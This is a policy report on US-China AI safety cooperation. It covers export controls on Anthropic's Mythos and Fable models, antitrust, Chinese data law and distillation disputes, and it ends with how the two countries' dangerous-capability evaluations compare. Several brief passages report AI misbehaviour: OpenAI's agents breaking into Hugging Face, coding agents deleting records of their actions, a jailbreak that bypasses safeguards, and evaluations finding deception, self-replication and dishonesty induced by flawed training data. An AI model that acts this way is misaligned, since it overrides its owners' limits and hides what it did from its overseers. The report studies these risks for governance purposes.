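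Lutnick eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he let listed trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 remained restricted, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

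Some of the restrictions survive in another form. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other organisations could have Mythos 5. Any company that wanted to give Chinese testers a similar model would have to expect the US government to contact it, regardless of how its lawyers interpreted the June letter.

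### Where lawyers disagree about model access

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. The second is a rule against helping military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, which does not readily explain why the restriction applies to Canadians.

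The main dispute is whether using a model counts as receiving technology. A user gets an answer to a prompt but never sees the weights or the code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls when no technology or source code was transferred. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau does not have that power yet.

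Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with effort, work back from the program to its source code. The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that an individual answer might be technology if it contains information someone needs to develop a controlled item. That could apply to an answer about building a weapon, but Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

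Lawyers are closer to agreement about the weights themselves. These probably count as technology, because anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture has the model. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 that would have controlled some unpublished weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

The narrower reading of the law seems stronger, but it would not have helped Anthropic much on the evening of 12 June, because a company that gets such a letter has to comply with it before disputing it.

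Commerce's November chip rule could also affect joint tests that need a lot of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule controls the chips rather than the use of a model, so it does not settle the argument over Fable. But anyone planning to run a large shared evaluation in a data centre such as one in Singapore should get advice first.

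### When American rivals are in the room

Antitrust law matters once several developers attend the same meeting. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, including trade with foreign countries. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

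Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, reviews the kinds of safety cooperation developers might want and thinks that red-teaming each other's models, sharing incident reports and building test models together are unlikely to cause serious legal trouble. The danger is that commercial details will slip into a technical conversation. If an engineer tells competitors that her company will finish its biological tests in March, she may reveal when its next model is coming out.

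An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because it limits output. Felstead takes four versions from an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett:

- A company that pauses by itself, without any agreement, has little to fear.
- Companies that sign a contract to pause when one of their models fails a test run a considerable risk that a court will condemn it automatically.
- Companies that each promise an independent auditor to stop if anyone's model fails are still restricting one another, though they would have a better argument for the rule of reason.
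- Companies that pause because the law requires it do not violate antitrust law.

If Washington and Beijing ordered a joint pause in AI development, American companies could safely comply, but arranging the same pause privately with a Chinese company such as Alibaba would expose them to legal risk.

Felstead argues that legal uncertainty alone discourages useful cooperation, and cites Anthropic's request for official guidance. Private parties can also sue, so a friendly administration does not fully protect companies. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's public models in 2025, and after the Fable episode Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Antitrust law seems to be a good reason for companies to keep release dates and prices out of the meeting, but a weak reason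 to skip it.

### What the Chinese engineer may say

China's rules are often vaguer than those in the United States. The Data Security Law of 2021 gives special protection to "important data", which could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. A company needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before sending such data abroad. The regulator relaxed this requirement in March 2024. Companies do not have to treat data as important unless officials have told them or publicly announced that it is, and data from academic cooperation can leave without an assessment if it contains neither important data nor personal information. A description of how to divide a study's volunteers into groups should not need an assessment. Detailed results about pathogens might, and records about the volunteers are also subject to privacy rules.

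The same law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. This could complicate work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements. CAISI does not enforce laws, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which also houses the bureau that enforces export controls. A cautious Chinese lawyer would want to know whether test logs shared with CAISI could reach that bureau.

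State secrets are harder to plan around because the category includes science and technology, and secrecy officials can rule on doubtful material after somebody has disclosed it. Passing state secrets abroad can bring a life sentence in the worst cases. A revision of the State Secrets Law that took effect in May 2024 added protection for "work secrets", which are internal official matters that are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. This affects CnAISDA's state-run members, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

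China also controls technology exports. Since 2020, its catalogue of restricted technologies has included recommendation algorithms and some "AI interactive interface" technology, which require a permit to export. The catalogue is aimed at products, so a conversation about testing probably would not need a permit, but the wording is loose enough that officials could decide otherwise. The Export Control Law covers dual-use items and applies when a Chinese citizen or company provides a controlled item to a foreigner, much like the American deemed-export rule.

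In June 2026, China added ten more American entities to its export control list, barring Chinese exporters from supplying them with dual-use items. The move was a response to Washington's longer list of military companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names the ten, which include drone makers and rare-earth producers but no frontier AI developer.

Chinese engineers sometimes cannot travel to meetings in the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the country, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. The government has published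 no such rules, so foreign organisers cannot look up who may travel. Meeting in Shanghai avoids this problem, but any export-controlled information an American participant shares there is an ordinary export.

### Four common acts

For the American engineer, the rules work out roughly like this:

| Act | Clearly allowed | Needs a licence or legal advice | Clearly barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a paper | Unclassified work open to everyone, including drafts sent to a Chinese co-author for publication | Work that draws on government tests or a partner's secrets | Classified information |
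| Describing a method in a closed meeting | Anything already public, or the bare fact that the company runs a test, if the company agrees | Unpublished details, even for a firm that is not on the Entity List | Unpublished technology for a listed firm, without a licence or an exclusion |
| Sending test questions | Questions from a public benchmark | Unpublished questions, above all on biology and hacking | Classified questions, or controlled technology without the required licence |
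| Giving model access | Pointing to open weights that anyone can download | Remote use of a closed model, or a copy of unpublished weights | Access that a government order forbids, or unpublished weights for a listed firm without a licence |

A company will usually need no licence to share an unpublished EAR99 method with a firm outside the Entity List. Such methods are in the middle column because somebody has to confirm the classification, the recipient and the intended use. Remote access is in that column because of the June order. American developers' terms of service mostly exclude customers in China, so a company would have to make an exception to its policy as well as comply with the law.

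With her employer's approval, the Chinese engineer can publish and discuss general methods fairly safely, but she should get advice before sending detailed biological material or internal test logs. If her company's model is open-weight, the two engineers can test it without sending each other anything.

### Making more of this legal

The easiest remedy is for the American company to publish the design of its volunteer test, without the questions, before the meeting. Its staff can then explain that design to anybody, including Zhipu. After that, engineers could use the standards exclusion to write a joint protocol, if they intend to publish it and keep controlled technology out of the drafts. Written agendas and minutes would help the engineers if somebody later accused them of giving away secrets, as happened to the nuclear laboratories in 1999.

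The company cannot rely on publication to discuss questions that are dangerous in themselves. It would have to apply for a licence, and officials would have good reason to refuse. For less sensitive exchanges, it could ask the bureau for an advisory opinion on whether a particular description needs a licence. Such opinions can be very useful, and a whole industry has relied on three of them about cloud software.

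Commerce could also issue a general licence for safety exchanges with listed Chinese developers. Six days after listing Huawei in 2019, the department issued a temporary general licence that let American companies keep developing 5G standards with it. A licence limited to test protocols and incident reports would be narrower, but any official who signed it would have to defend helping a company that the department accuses of aiding China's military.

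Companies that provide model access need clearer rules more than they need permission. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so developers know which models it might restrict. Congress could settle the bureau's authority by passing or rejecting the remote-access bill.

Felstead would amend the law on joint research ventures to cover short, reviewable pauses for safety. That law already guarantees the rule of reason for many such ventures. He also favours an antitrust exemption for sharing information about frontier risks, modelled on a 2015 law for cyber threats. Congress would have to pass both changes. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act sooner by replacing the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department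 and ask whether it would sue. Felstead suspects that they have held back from asking because the department might decline to answer, which would leave them more exposed than before.

China's Cyberspace Administration could announce that test methods and summary results are not "important data". The 2024 rules also let free-trade zones, including Shanghai's, list the data that needs review and allow the rest to leave the country, so a local pilot is possible. For travel, the Chinese authorities would only need to approve named delegates in advance, but American engineers cannot apply for that approval on their counterparts' behalf.

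## Why companies take part or stay away

A company that can legally talk to a foreign competitor still needs a reason to do so. Lim and Kok (2026) pointed out in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the alert system Bessent proposed in September had no role for the private sector. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that companies in both countries would keep "pressing for an advantage" anyway.

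### What a company could gain or lose

The most obvious gain for companies is early warning. If a Chinese developer finds that its coding agents have started deleting records of what they did, an American developer training similar agents would like to know before its own agents do the same. Common tests would also help, because a company that sells in many countries could run one test that customers and regulators in all of them understood.

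A channel might also reduce the pressure to cut corners. A developer that delays a model for a month to fix a fault loses business to competitors that skip the work. It can expect to lose less if it knows its competitors run the same tests. Engineers in both countries complain about this pressure. Liu Shengyu, who writes code at DeepSeek that makes models run faster, explained in a personal blog post in September why he keeps working on systems that may soon replace him. If he slacked off, he wrote, "other companies' models would develop all the same" (translated in Zhang, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the employees' open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

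A company's lawyers can imagine the losses from taking part more easily than the gains. Sharing a warning may reveal what the company's next model can do. Customers may leave a supplier that admits its model misbehaved, and investors may sell its shares, which matters to Zhipu and MiniMax now that they trade in Hong Kong. An American company could also anger the officials who decide which of its models foreigners may use. A Chinese engineer who discloses too much abroad could face more serious consequences.

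A small game with invented numbers shows how these gains and losses combine. An American and a Chinese company have each found a fault that the other's models probably share, and each must decide whether to warn the other without knowing what the other will do. A company that receives a warning gains 4 points. The sender gains 1 point, because an accident at one developer hurts the whole industry, but loses 3 points through exposed secrets, lost customers and political trouble. The American company's total comes first in each pair.

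| | Chinese company shares | Chinese company holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **American company shares** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **American company holds back** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each company does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. It gets 4 points instead of 2 if the other shares, and 0 instead of −2 if the other doesn't. Both therefore keep quiet and get 0 points each, although they would get 2 each if both shared.

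The companies could reduce what they lose by sharing if they agreed on a short warning form with no commercial details. If the loss fell from 3 points to half a point, each company would gain by sharing even if it heard nothing in return. The loss may already be this small for warnings about criminals who misuse both companies' models, because these warnings reveal more about the criminals than about the models.

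The other way is to keep meeting. Suppose each company shares until the other holds back, and then never shares again. Steady sharing earns 2 points per meeting, while holding back earns 4 points once and nothing afterwards. If *p* is the chance that each meeting will lead to another, steady sharing earns 2/(1 − *p*) points in total, which is more than 4 when *p* is above one half. That chance could easily be lower if either government might cancel the channel over the next chip dispute. This also assumes that each company can tell when the other is holding back, which is doubtful, since a company that reports nothing may have found nothing.

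The payoffs change if one company is well ahead. If a Chinese warning is worth only 2 points to the American company, the company gets 0 when both share, the same as when neither does, so it has no reason to take part. American executives who believe Bessent's description of China as "substantially behind" may see a channel this way. They may be underestimating the value of Chinese warnings, since Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks produced results similar to Anthropic's.

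### The distillation dispute

The companies would also have to share information with people they accuse of stealing from them, or who have accused them. The public quarrel over distillation grew in February, when Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these details:

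| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted to copy | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Work by AI agents, coding, computer use, vision | The data matched senior employees' public profiles |
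| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools | The data, the servers used, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the developers used resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

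Anthropic published these totals and a general description of how it traced the accounts, but no logs or account records. It also published an approximation of one prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and would look harmless on its own. Anthropic's evidence is that tens of thousands of variations came from coordinated accounts, but outsiders cannot check this without the logs.

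The details still make the accusation fairly credible, and Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their own systems in some cases. But Anthropic was also arguing for tighter chip controls, and it used the copying to explain away Chinese developers' apparent success under the existing ones. It warned, without giving test results, that copied models were unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges.

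American developers responded by helping each other. Anthropic sent technical clues to other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also shared information about copying through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry group for safety. Competitors can evidently share sensitive information quickly when they think an outsider is stealing from all of them. Here the suspected outsiders were Chinese, which makes a channel harder to set up because the Forum would otherwise be a natural host for meetings with Chinese developers.

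The White House took up the complaint in April and accused China of copying on an industrial scale. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued that the copied abilities might not last as American companies got better at detecting and blocking the copying.

On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. They accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad), as well as the original three developers, of taking billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). *US intelligence advisory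 names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies also listed which American models each company had targeted.

The advisory is more detailed than the earlier accusations. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) describes some of the methods, such as buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The agencies added that the companies had probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness, a weaker charge than acting on its orders.

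China denied all the allegations. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer reporters' questions.

Both governments may be partly right. Chinese developers could have copied a great deal and still done most of the difficult research themselves. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much copying contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

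The accusations are a problem for a technologist-led channel because it needs the accused companies to take part. Zhipu's chief executive and a StepFun employee had signed IDAIS statements on AI safety. An American engineer who wants to explain a test to someone at Moonshot must now persuade managers who believe Moonshot has already taken millions of answers from an American model. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that the governments could discuss distillation at a later meeting, once they trusted each other more. Engineers could reasonably leave distillation to the governments and begin with subjects that reveal nothing worth copying.

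### Who gets to use Claude and Mythos

Anthropic has the strictest policy on Chinese customers. It does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and since September 2025 it has refused any business that is more than half Chinese-owned. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that turning away such customers cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue. The policy fits the view Anthropic set out in May that democracies must lead in developing AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

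No Chinese institution takes part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives chosen organisations access to its Mythos model so that they can find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. An obvious reason is that it could not have controlled what anyone did with the flaws the model found. Since the Commerce Department's order in June, the company would also have had to consider the US government's reaction.

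American officials cite Mythos as a reason to talk about AI's dangers, but because of the refusals, Chinese engineers cannot examine it and have to rely on Anthropic's account of what it can do. American engineers, by contrast, can download a recent Kimi model and test it themselves.

Chinese users get some benefit from Glasswing, because when a partner repairs a flaw in open-source software, anyone in China can install the repaired version. This doesn't help with programs used only in China. Anthropic could help a little more, without giving anyone in China the model, by telling Chinese programmers about flaws it finds in software they maintain. The former officials in Kimmel's survey thought that finding and repairing such flaws was one of the few topics on which the two governments could make progress.

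Other companies seem more willing to include China. OpenAI has said it would support a global AI body that includes China. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have called for an international body to examine frontier models and set standards, according to iFeng's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026) ("1,100 employees of AI giants petition the US to slow AI development"). Staff at Chinese and American companies have also signed some of the same scientific statements.

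Supporting a global body commits a company to little while no such body exists. Letting foreign engineers examine an unreleased model would be a much larger concession, and no developer in either country has publicly offered that to the other side.

### What companies promised in Seoul and Beijing

Companies in both countries have already made similar safety promises, mostly in separate groups. In May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The organisers had approached several Chinese companies, but only Zhipu signed. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed their own safety commitments.

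*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the two texts. In both, companies promise to red-team their models for severe threats, tell the public what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer thinks the Chinese text drew directly on the Seoul one. He explains that Chinese officials often prefer a domestic version of an international idea because it has more legitimacy at home.

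The main difference is over red lines. The Seoul signatories agreed to decide which risks would be intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. The Chinese companies made no comparable promise, but they committed to more on data security and to safety measures for open-source models, which the Seoul text does not specifically cover. Singer suspects that the Chinese government did not want to seem to be holding back an industry it was counting on for growth.

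The companies have a mixed record of keeping these promises. The easiest Seoul promise to check was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did so. xAI had only a draft ready and finished it that August, and Zhipu missed the deadline. In China, the closest measure is Concordia's count, which found that only half of the leading developers had published safety test results. That is a poor result for companies that promised transparency, though some of those counted may not have made that promise.

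The most demanding Seoul promise was not to develop or release a model if the company could not keep the model's risks below set thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models, so outsiders rarely know whether it has kept this promise. Companies can also change their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were already in place, and gave competition as one of its reasons.

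A channel could make such promises easier to compare. If Chinese and American engineers agreed on what a red-teaming report should contain, readers could see which developers had done the testing. The engineers could start from the similar wording of the two texts.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter warning that AI may soon do most AI research itself and improve faster than people can understand or control it. They want society to have the option of slowing AI progress to gain time. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

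The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) ("More than 1,100 OpenAI and Anthropic employees call for AI to brake") contrasts the letter with the one Elon Musk backed in 2023, which called for an immediate pause and had few signatories who worked on the leading models. The 2026 signatories want working brakes in place before they are needed. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed the letter. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected the same day that preaching doom and centralising control was the greater danger, although his own chief scientist had signed.

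Tools for pacing the whole frontier would have to work in China, although the letter does not name the country. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for periods of very rapid progress and prepare ways to check that both sides follow them. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, signed the letter but said he wanted developers to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

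### Amodei's two essays

Amodei went further in September. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models because AI had begun speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in might be a small version of something much worse. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check how it trains models and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
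2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

China comes last in this plan but also limits the rest of it. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If they slowed more, Chinese projects could pull ahead, which he believes could let China dominate democracies militarily. He also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

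These positions are hard to combine. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead is perhaps seven or eight months. The rest of the time would have to come from a wider lead or an agreement with China, and trying to widen the lead makes an agreement less likely. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, adds that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and tempt it to act while it still could.

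The Chinese reaction was hostile. China's Commerce Ministry called the essay proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back. Xiao Qian, who generally favours cooperation, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

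Chinese developers have been less vocal. Liu's blog post, published the day after Amodei's essay, is only one employee's opinion, but it spread widely. He wants the best AI to be open and cheap, and wrote, "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that". If a channel brought him together with Anthropic's engineers, they would start with agreement about the race and deep suspicion about who should win it.

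The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out on 30 November and is mostly about American law. Amodei proposes rules on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators and the speed of AI-driven research. He repeats that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety and keep its export controls, and in a footnote he welcomes the new incident hotline. He still rejects a halt because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

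Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project that Amodei's essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead is far shorter than that, he concludes that the United States probably needs a deal with China, and that Amodei now says too little about one.

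### Could companies agree by themselves?

Singer hoped in early 2025 that companies would build "temporary scaffolding" for AI governance while the two governments remained far apart. The safety commitments seem to support him, since companies in both countries made similar promises without a treaty. But governments were involved in both sets of commitments. Britain and South Korea organised the Seoul commitments, and a Chinese industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the December commitments. Singer notes that proposals from this alliance have become Chinese regulations, so a Chinese company had reason to take the alliance seriously.

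Companies have cooperated more independently within the United States. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. American and Chinese companies could probably also cooperate in modest ways, such as agreeing on the format of a safety report or warning each other about a criminal group. In the payoff game, these are the warnings that a company loses little by sending and would send even without a reply.

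American and Chinese companies are unlikely to reach an agreement to slow down. American companies would risk an antitrust case, and Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants needs government support. A Chinese company could not easily promise a foreign competitor that it would delay a model its own government wanted. Neither company could check that the other had kept its promise. Outside evaluators might eventually help by confirming a delay without disclosing the reasons for it. Both companies would have to trust the same evaluators or accept each other's.

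### The risk that companies write the rules for themselves

Companies know the most about frontier AI, so they will probably have a large say in any tests or thresholds a channel produces. According to Huxiu, some critics of the employees' letter suspected the leading developers of trying to change the rules of a competition that was going badly for them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public.

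In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. He explains that banking regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a problem at Anthropic can report it but cannot fine the company or stop a release.

A company's proposal can be judged partly by how much it would burden the company making it. Embedded evaluators burden Anthropic because they may find things that embarrass it, and refusing Chinese-owned customers cost it money. Tighter chip controls hurt Anthropic's competitors and don't burden Anthropic, so the case for them needs better evidence than Anthropic's word. The same caution applies to Chinese companies, whose safety promises left out the red lines that could have stopped them from releasing a model.

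A channel can limit this problem by dividing the work. Company engineers should explain how models fail and whether a proposed test is practical. People with no stake in a developer should decide which results are acceptable, and publish their reasons. That would also make it easier for Chinese engineers to accept a threshold that an American company suggested.

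## Comparing safety tests across the two countries

A shared safety test needs the least government help of any tool a channel might produce. Engineers already write such tests, and anyone can download many of the models. China's Shanghai AI Lab and America's CAISI have made an unplanned start by both running some of their tests on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). But each chose its own tasks, settings and thresholds, so their results are hard to compare.

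### From a harm to a number

A dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can help with serious harm, has to start from a precisely described harm. "Cyber risk" is too vague. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts AI's risks into five broad areas and points out that a single incident often falls into several of them. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) narrows a harm down by asking where people use the model, who or what poses the threat, and which ability makes the harm possible. For example, the harm might be an untrained criminal using a downloaded model to break into a hospital's network. Developers can help with this step. Three Zhipu employees worked with Concordia AI on the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), according to its list of contributors.

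The engineers then choose tasks that stand in for the harm. In ExploitBench, a popular set, a model is given 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and must build the most powerful attack it can from each. Another test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Breaking all the way in takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds might still fail against a well-guarded company.

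Next, testers decide how hard to try to draw the ability out of the model, which can change the result a good deal. When CAISI gave Zhipu's GLM-5.2 maths problems without the developer's recommended prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers also have to set how much text the model may produce, which tools it gets, how many attempts count, and whether its safeguards are on. CAISI checks its set-up by first trying to reproduce a score that the developer has published. If it can't, something is probably wrong with the installation.

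The same test results can look very different depending on how they are scored. ExploitBench awards partial credit through 16 markers of progress. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on that scale, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. If only the worst outcome counts, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine, Kimi K3 scores zero out of 41 and the American models average about 20. Partial credit is better for seeing an ability develop, while the strict score is better for judging whether an attack would work.

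CAISI combines many tests with a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance of success is

*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then scales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, according to CAISI (2026). The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds, so it should solve roughly 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which is doubtful for a model that is good at mathematics and poor at hacking.

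A test score can guide safety decisions only after someone decides which score is too high. Shanghai AI Lab sets a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. A developer can release a model below the yellow line with ordinary monitoring. If the model falls between the lines, the developer should add safeguards and control the release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should stop development or release until the risk has been reduced.

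CAISI's reports instead compare Chinese models with American ones. Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the best American models, but it got through the whole simulated company network in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model could still attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once somebody had given it a way in.

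Ten attempts are also too few for most thresholds. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from well under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If two countries agreed to act when a model succeeded in a tenth of attempts, they would need to run the test far more than ten times.

The engineers should decide what they will publish before they see the results. CAISI committed to its set of tests before running them on DeepSeek V4, so it could not drop the ones where the model did well. A useful report would also give the exact model version, the settings, the number of refusals and the margin of error. The Kimi K3 assessment does not name the American models behind its averages, so a Chinese team could not repeat the comparison.

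### What Chinese and American testers have found

Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 evaluation covered 18 models, nine of them American, eight Chinese and one French. Thirteen were open-weight. The researchers tested for seven kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication (a model copying itself to other machines), and collusion between AI agents. They placed the models in zones for every risk except collusion.

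No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication, and most models crossed it for persuasion. The researchers could not rule out that most models had also crossed it for biological and chemical weapons, and they wanted more detailed work before drawing firmer conclusions. Newer models also tended to score worse on safety for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

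Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published an update under the same title in February, revising five of the seven areas and covering 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and eight Chinese ones. The models could solve easy and medium hacking puzzles but failed those that needed long planning, and they seldom found the mistake when a first attempt went wrong. The team also found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 percent of its training data was flawed. Engineers elsewhere could check results like this on their own models.

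Like Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has its own set of tests, which *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presented the same month. American engineers would therefore first have to choose which Chinese tests to compare their results with.

CAISI has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models:

| Published | Chinese models | Main findings |
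|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three from DeepSeek, against four American ones on 19 tests | With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for American models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier |
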